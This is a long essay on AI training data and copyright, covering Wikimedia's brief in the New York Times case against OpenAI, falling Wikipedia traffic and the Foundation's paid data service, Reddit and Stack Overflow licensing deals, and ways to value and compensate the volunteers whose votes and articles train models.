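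Bommarito and colleagues argue that a developer could still be in breach of contract. They cite a survey of 279 cases in which American courts usually allowed contract claims to proceed alongside copyright law. This argument is a serious problem for a developer who ignores a website's ban on automated copying, since the ban may apply even to fair use. It is weaker for CC BY-SA, because that licence, even if it is a contract, exempts fair use in its own text.

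Creative Commons, which writes the licences, said in 2023 that there were strong arguments that training generative models on copyrighted works would be fair use in most cases in the United States. Its later guidance says that the licence's conditions apply when a developer does need copyright permission. The developer would then have to give credit in a reasonable way and consider whether a model or its output counts as an adaptation that the developer must share under the same terms.

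Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it didn't store them. If other courts follow Munich, a company that distributes a model may also be distributing Wikipedia articles the model has memorised, which would make it harder to argue that the share-alike condition doesn't apply. EU copyright law also has an exception that allows commercial text and data mining unless the copyright owner has opted out.

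Creative Commons has accepted that many people who chose its licences didn't have AI training in mind. In June 2025 it proposed "CC signals", a way for those who look after collections to ask AI developers for something in return, such as credit or a contribution to the project. The signals would be requests more than legal conditions, so they would do little to restrain a company that doesn't care. They could still show what contributors want where copyright gives contributors no control.

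### Wikimedia's brief in the case against OpenAI

A federal court in New York may soon decide how much permission AI companies need to train models on copyrighted works. The case combines lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by *The New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others. The publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The companies say a model learns from the works instead of reproducing them, while the publishers say training is unlicensed copying for products that compete with theirs.

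On 29 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation asked to submit a brief supporting neither side. Rijo (2026) reports in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* that the Foundation argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but copying web pages into answers probably was not. It also argued that copying a page from a website shouldn't count as a "use" under copyright law, which would weaken the publishers' attempt to hold OpenAI liable for collecting the text.

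The copying that Wikimedia objects to is called retrieval. When someone asks a chatbot about the Eiffel Tower, it may search the web, copy passages from a few pages into its prompt and write an answer from them. Unlike in training, the company can identify the particular pages being used at the time. It could credit them and pass on their licence, which would mostly avoid the difficulty that Bommarito and colleagues found with trained models.

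The Wikimedia Foundation has practical reasons to accept AI training. Wright (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*, reports that language models help it find illegally posted personal information and help editors with their work. The Foundation said that entirely ruling out fair use for developing such models would be "contrary to the purposes of copyright law". But The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes a post in which the Foundation warned that blanket fair use could lead to "a more closed web", with fewer of the sources that Wikipedia depends on. The Foundation also has paid agreements with several AI companies, so it has its own interests in the outcome.

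The brief is more accommodating than the Foundation's reply to Bommarito and colleagues, but the two can be reconciled. The reply explained what the licence requires of people who need it, and the brief says that training probably doesn't need it. The difference still matters a great deal to editors, because if the court agrees with the brief, a company could train on their articles without meeting the conditions they attached to them. The Foundation can give its opinion of the law, but it can't consent for the editors because it doesn't own their articles.

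Wikimedia's distinction also leaves out one way training can harm a site. A model that has learned an article well enough can answer a reader's question without retrieving anything. ChatGPT was already drawing people away from Stack Overflow before it could search the web, and rules for retrieval would have done little to prevent this. Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) argues that courts should count what society loses when AI weakens sources such as Wikipedia, as well as what it gains.

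The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI on 1 September, telling the court that fair use protects training (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times’ copyright case*, Associated Press). In its filing, the department warned that misunderstanding fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress (United States, 2026). The law professor Sag notes that the department wants courts to judge training separately from any infringing output, which is broadly how Wikimedia divides the question. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that training has no transformative purpose and that companies can already buy licences for it.

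*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November, and lists Wikimedia among the organisations supporting neither party. Both sides have asked the judge to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and he had not yet ruled in mid-November.

A win for the publishers could make Wikipedia more attractive to developers, because its licence already gives permission to anyone who meets its conditions, whereas developers would have to negotiate with the *Times*. Those conditions would then apply to training, and the companies would have to work out how to credit thousands of editors in a language model. Whichever side won, copyright law would still let developers freely use the judgements of people who voted on an answer or tapped a thumbs-up, even if the court required permission to use the text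 being judged.

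## What contributors get back

AI companies can lawfully train on most votes and ratings without paying for them, but contributors and the sites they use still get some things in return.

| Return | Example | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Free tools | Arena's visitors use expensive models without paying | Anyone who visits, whether or not they vote |
| Better tools | Korean Wikipedia has translation software built on a language model | 55 editors in its first ten months |
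| Open data and models | OpenAssistant published its dataset and models | Anyone, but mostly people who can train or run a model |
| Credit | Aya's volunteers appear as authors of a research paper | 14 of the paper's 33 authors |
| Money for the host | AI companies pay for fast access to Wikipedia's content | The Wikimedia Foundation |
| Money for individuals | Yupp, a chatbot website, paid people for ratings | Users who cashed out before it closed |
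| A say in decisions | Wikipedia's volunteers elect some of the Foundation's trustees | Editors who vote |

Often someone other than the contributor benefits most from the work. Wikipedia is the best-documented case because its host publishes financial accounts and its volunteers argue about them in public.

### Fewer readers for Wikipedia

For most of Wikipedia's history, search engines sent it readers in return for its content. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, describe a loop in which editors write articles, Google sends readers to those articles, and some of the readers become editors or donors. Tarkowski works for the think tank Open Future and Valdelli for Wikimedia CH, the Swiss association that commissioned the study, so they have an interest in Wikipedia's survival.

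They argue that AI is breaking this loop. Chatbots and the AI summaries in search results answer questions using Wikipedia's text, so many people have no reason to visit the site. The share of its human traffic that came from search engines fell from 48% in 2022 to 36% in 2025. Human page views fell by 8% in 2025, and the decline averaged 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. Google collected two web pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher in 2020, and 18 by mid-2025.

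Automated programs now account for 35% of Wikipedia's traffic but 65% of the traffic that costs most to serve. In *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) quote the Wikimedia Foundation's complaint that "our content is free, our infrastructure is not", and ask whether the hosts of free content are in effect subsidising AI companies.

Good evidence shows that readers are leaving Wikipedia, but there is less evidence that editors and donors are leaving too. Tarkowski and Valdelli themselves treat a fall in editing as hypothetical. The research reviewed in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found only muted effects on editing. The Wikimedia Foundation also had record revenue in the year to June 2025, according to *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*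 (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025). Editing and donations could still fall later, because many of today's editors and donors discovered Wikipedia when more people visited it.

Tarkowski and Valdelli suggest that AI companies could also give Wikipedia information in return, such as what people ask chatbots and which answers they rate badly. If many users gave a thumbs-down to answers about a local election, for example, editors could check whether the article was out of date. This would cost the companies little, although they would have to remove private details first.

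### What AI companies pay Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation launched a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, in 2021. Companies can still copy Wikipedia for free, so customers pay for fast, reliable delivery in a format that suits their software. In January 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google and several smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the partners that Tarkowski and Valdelli describe.

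The service is profitable but small. Wikimedia Enterprise reported revenue of $8.3 million for the year to June 2025, 4% of the Foundation's total, and costs of $4.4 million. Its paid tier had 13 customers, an average of about $640,000 each, although some paid in kind or were on trial. After losses in earlier years, its total profit since January 2022 was $646,000. The partners announced in 2026 may have increased that profit since.

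Editors receive none of the money directly. It helps pay for the site they use and makes the Foundation less dependent on donations, which benefits anyone who edits because they want Wikipedia to exist. Editors who object to AI training get nothing from it and can't keep their articles out of the service.

Some critics think the agreements threaten Wikipedia's independence. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) call them "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the fencing-off of something that belonged to everyone. The comparison is weak because anyone can still copy the articles for free. They also wrongly claim that the Foundation began pursuing such deals only after AI companies had overloaded its servers. The service had already opened in 2021, with Google as its first paying customer.

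Khattar and Kostakis have a better argument about dependence, since a company that supplies much of Wikipedia's budget could influence it by threatening to leave. The Foundation limits revenue from Enterprise to 30% of its annual total, which would have been about $62 million in 2024–25, more than seven times what the service earned. But the limit applies to all customers together, so Khattar and Kostakis also want a cap on each company's share. They want the Foundation to reserve some of the money for Wikipedias in languages with few resources.

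Volunteers have an indirect say in these agreements. They don't vote on the contracts, but they elect some members of the board of trustees, which receives advance notice of very large or unusual ones. In 2025 they elected Bobby Shabangu and Michał Buczyński, but the existing board had removed two other candidates before voting began. Oltrepier and colleagues report that the removal was unprecedented and drew criticism.

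### Korean Wikipedia's translation tool

Korean editors have had more control over WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English Wikipedia articles and adapt their links, citations and formatting. A Korean editor built it with funding from Wikimedia Korea, so it wasn't something an AI company provided in return for Wikipedia's text. Still, it shows that contributors can benefit from language models when they have the money and skill to build what they need.

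Song and colleagues interviewed ten WikiVault users and analysed the site's public records. In the first ten months after the tool's release in spring 2025, 55 editors used it to create 7,607 articles, an average of 138 each. They were about one in a thousand of the site's editors but produced 11.1% of new articles and 27% of the text added to the site. One newcomer thought he might have given up on Wikipedia without the tool. Another user translated an article after putting it off for two decades.

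Most of the benefit went to editors who were already committed, since nearly 80% of users had made more than 1,000 edits before trying WikiVault. Other volunteers had to check the results. One interviewee counted 3,366 translations awaiting review. WikiVault's articles were also about 14 percentage points more likely than similar new articles to lose some text in the week they were created. Some editors worried that Korean Wikipedia would come to mirror the English one, because the translations brought over English editors' choices about what to include.

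The community responded by organising reviews and events to write about local subjects. After a public discussion, it limited how many times a day each person could use the tool, starting on 23 February 2026. But most editors had no say before the release. The people behind WikiVault waited to announce it until others could try it, because they expected an exhausting argument about AI.

Smaller communities may lack enough experienced editors to do this. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Τα «σκοτεινά κοινά»* (2026), a Greek summary of Tarkowski and Valdelli's study, reports that editors of four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Greenlandic Wikipedia's administrators closed it in September 2025 because they believed AI-generated text was harming the language.

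### Reddit and Stack Overflow sell access

Reddit has earned far more from AI companies than Wikipedia has. In the prospectus it gave investors before selling shares to the public in 2024, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Reuters reported that one of these, with Google, was worth about $60 million a year. Reddit announced an agreement with OpenAI that May.

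Reddit's users got no share of the licensing revenue. When the company went public, it reserved about 8% of the shares on offer for a group that included active users and moderators. They had to pay the full offer price of $34 a share, and the shares closed at $50.44 on the first day. This gave people with money to invest a good chance to profit, but it gave nothing to those who couldn't afford shares or had stopped using the site.

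Stack Overflow announced agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May, without disclosing the prices. OpenAI promised to credit the site in ChatGPT. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation is asking a court to recognise a similar duty to give credit when chatbots retrieve web pages.

Some Stack Overflow members deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages after the OpenAI announcement. Moderators restored the text and suspended some of the protesters, including one programmer for seven days. The site correctly said that its members had licensed their answers permanently and that deletions hurt other readers. But the members had expected to help other programmers, and a credit in ChatGPT didn't let them refuse the new use.

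The agreements were also part of a wider move to restrict free access. In July 2024, Stack Overflow's parent company stopped posting its regular archive of questions, answers and vote totals on the Internet Archive. To get it, people had to log in and agree not to use it to train language models. Tarkowski and Valdelli argue that restrictions at Reddit and Stack Overflow turned shared knowledge into something the owners could sell, rather than protecting it.

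Stack Overflow may also have less new material to sell. Its members asked more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak, and that number has fallen by more than 75% since late 2022, according to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ.

### What it would have cost to pay OpenAssistant's volunteers

One way to value unpaid work is to estimate what it would cost to hire people to do it. OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers completed about 625,000 tasks. If each task took two minutes, the work took about 20,800 hours. Paying people $15 an hour to do it would cost about $312,500, or about $23 per volunteer.

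Both the time and the wage are assumptions. Two minutes seems a reasonable average, because people wrote about 153,000 of the dataset's messages and most of the other tasks were reviews and rankings. If writing a message took five minutes and every other task took one, the average would be just under two. The next table shows the total under other assumptions, using wages close to those annotators have earned in Kenya and the United States.

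| Average time per task | At $2 an hour | At $15 an hour | At $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $20,800 | $156,300 | $260,400 |
| 2 minutes | $41,700 | $312,500 | $520,800 |
| 10 minutes | $208,300 | $1,562,500 | $2,604,200 |

The average per volunteer therefore ranges from about $1.50 to $193, though most volunteers gave less than the average and the most active gave much more. These totals leave out recruitment, management and a data company's profit, so a developer buying the same work would have paid more.

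Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor used the same approach for Reddit's moderators in a 2022 study. They estimated that moderators worked at least 466 hours a day without pay. At $20 an hour, this was worth $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's revenue in 2019.

### Why other methods give different answers

An hour of work costs the same whether or not it improves a model. *Data Shapley*, a method that Ghorbani and Zou published in 2019, values data by its effect on the model instead. It imagines people contributing one after another in every possible order. A person's value is the average of

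score with that person and everyone before them − score with only the people before them.

Suppose a reward model with no data predicts people's choices correctly 50% of the time. Ana's votes would raise its accuracy by 10 percentage points. Ben's votes contain the same information, so his and Ana's together would also add 10. Chloe's votes are on a different subject and would add another 10, bringing the accuracy to 70%.

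| Contributor | Loss if only this person leaves | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 points | 5 points |
| Ben | 0 points | 5 points |
| Chloe | 10 points | 10 points |

Ana adds 10 points in the half of the orders where she comes before Ben and nothing in the other half, so her value is 5 points. The three values add up to the full 20-point gain. If we measured only the loss when one person leaves, Ana and Ben would each get a value of zero, even though the model would lose 10 points if both left. This is also why a group can bargain when its members can't individually.

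Three contributors have six possible orders, but 13,500 have far too many to test, and each test can require training a model. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample some of the orders and estimate the rest. The results also depend on what the developer measures. Training on OpenAssistant's rankings improved the model's rating from an AI judge but lowered its programming score, so the rankings had a positive value on one test and a negative value on the other, though neither value is an amount of money.

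A third way to estimate what contributors should get is to divide revenue among them. LAION gave OpenAssistant's data away, so each volunteer's share would be zero. Reddit's $203 million in contracts, divided among the 73 million people who used it on an average day in late 2023, comes to less than $3 each. A company's revenue also pays for computers and staff, and there is no settled formula for what fraction should go to contributors.

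The methods separately estimate what the company saved, how much the model improved and what the company earned. Replacement cost is the easiest to estimate and works well for a project that could have hired people, but it is a poor guide to the value of rare contributions. OpenAssistant's 14 Hindi messages would have cost $17.50 at five minutes each and $15 an hour, but they might have been worth much more to a model with no other Hindi data, or nothing if 14 were too few to learn from.

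### Whether a voluntary exchange can be exploitative

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that an exchange can be unfair even when both sides agree to it and benefit. Suppose a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stranded in a blizzard and charges ten times the usual price. The motorist agrees and is better off than without the tow, but the driver has used the emergency to take an unfair share of the benefit. Arena's defenders can reasonably say that voters agree to take part and get useful tools in return, but by Wertheimer's argument the exchange could still be unfair.

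Wertheimer's test compares a price with what people would pay in a competitive market where neither side could exploit the other's ignorance or desperation. Arena may pass this test for votes, because so many people are willing to vote for free that the market price of a casual vote could be close to nothing. The permanent licence over visitors' conversations is harder to defend, since many visitors don't know they are granting it. A weakness of the test is that paying Kenyan annotators $2 an hour could pass if that is the local market rate, even though poverty helps keep the rate low.

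Wertheimer also took seriously a puzzle for anyone who wants to ban such exchanges. Arena would have wronged nobody by never offering free chatbots, so if the offer leaves its visitors better off, it seems odd that making it is worse than making no offer. One answer is that a company that chooses to deal with people owes them fair terms, even if it had no duty to deal with them. But a rule that led Arena to close would leave its visitors worse off, so it makes more sense to improve the terms than to ban the exchange.

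Another reply is that a gift creates no debt, just as someone who donates a book to a library can't charge its readers. This argument works well for OpenAssistant's volunteers, most of whom knew they were creating public data. It works much less well for people who didn't know they were giving anything, such as Meta AI users whose choice not to tap a heart was used as feedback.

People also give for particular purposes. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had used a patient's cells to develop a commercial product. California's highest court ruled that the patient didn't own the cells and so had no property claim to the profits, but that he could sue the doctor for failing to disclose a financial interest before treating him. Contributors might similarly have good reason to complain about secrecy even if nobody owes them a share of the revenue.

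Defenders of free use also argue that public goods are for everyone, including companies. When an AI developer copies an article about the Eiffel Tower, the article is still there for the next reader, and Wikipedia's licence has always allowed commercial use. But Wikipedia's servers have limited capacity, and chatbots may reduce the number of people who maintain the articles. The argument justifies free use of the text better than free use of the servers. It doesn't apply to a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps that feedback instead of adding it to a public resource.

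Even people who accept that AI companies owe something may disagree about whom to pay. Noroozian and colleagues point out that shared resources often have no single owner to compensate. Paying the host is the simplest solution, but it works only if contributors trust the host to spend the money on the project.

### What the proposed remedies have achieved

In 2018, Arrieta-Ibarra, Lanier, Weyl and colleagues proposed treating data as labour, so that the people who supply it would earn wages and have organisations to bargain on their behalf. Companies pay expert annotators but still get most ordinary users' feedback for free. Book authors have done much better by using copyright. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. People who vote on AI models' answers have no comparable legal claim.

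Yupp, which opened in June 2025 with $33 million from investors, came closest to testing the idea with chatbot feedback. Its users compared answers from different models and earned credits, which they could spend on more chats or exchange for up to $50 a month. A user who reached that limit every month would have earned $600 a year, while Arena's revenue comes to about $10 a year per monthly visitor. Few users would reach the limit, but the gap suggests that it is hard to pay people much for casual ratings. Yupp announced in spring 2026 that it was closing, although one start-up's failure doesn't prove that the idea can't work.

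**Bargaining and strikes.** A data union would bargain for many people at once. The American politician Andrew Yang started one such effort, the Data Dividend Project, in 2020, but it hasn't won regular payments from the large technology companies. Volunteers have achieved more by striking when a site needed their continuing work. In June 2023, moderators on Stack Overflow and its sister sites stopped work over a rule that kept them from removing many posts they suspected AI had written. They returned in August after the company agreed to new rules on such posts and made commitments about public access to its data.

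Also in June 2023, moderators closed thousands of Reddit forums to protest new charges for outside apps that used the site's data. Reddit had justified the charges partly by saying it shouldn't give valuable data to large companies for free. It made exceptions for some accessibility apps but kept the charges, and it warned moderators that it could replace them if they didn't reopen their forums. Moderators have some power because a site needs them every day, but people who delete old answers have much less because the site and AI companies can keep copies.

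**Levies.** Khattar and Kostakis propose a "commons levy" on companies that make heavy use of shared resources. It wouldn't require calculating what each vote is worth. A 1% levy on an AI company with revenue of $10 billion would raise $100 million, about 12 times what Wikimedia Enterprise earned in 2024–25. Many European countries already have a similar levy for private copying. Buyers of devices such as phones pay a small charge, which collecting societies pass on to authors and performers. But voters and most Wikipedia editors don't belong to collecting societies, so lawmakers would have to decide which projects should receive the money.

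**Publishing data and models.** The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but not the content itself. A company can list preference data without saying how much of it came from people, as Google and Anthropic do in their summaries.

Organisations that publish voluntarily have given contributors more. The French government's compar:IA releases its users' preferences, and public projects such as Switzerland's Apertus release whole models. In July 2026 Open Future helped launch Mosaic, a group of organisations that look after shared knowledge or build public AI (Open Future, *Launch of Mosaic*, 2026). Mosaic is too new to have produced much.

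Publishing feedback lets contributors benefit without anyone having to price their work, but it also helps large AI companies, which have the most computing power to use what others release. A legal duty to publish feedback would need exceptions for private conversations, because a company can't safely publish every chat that a user has rated.
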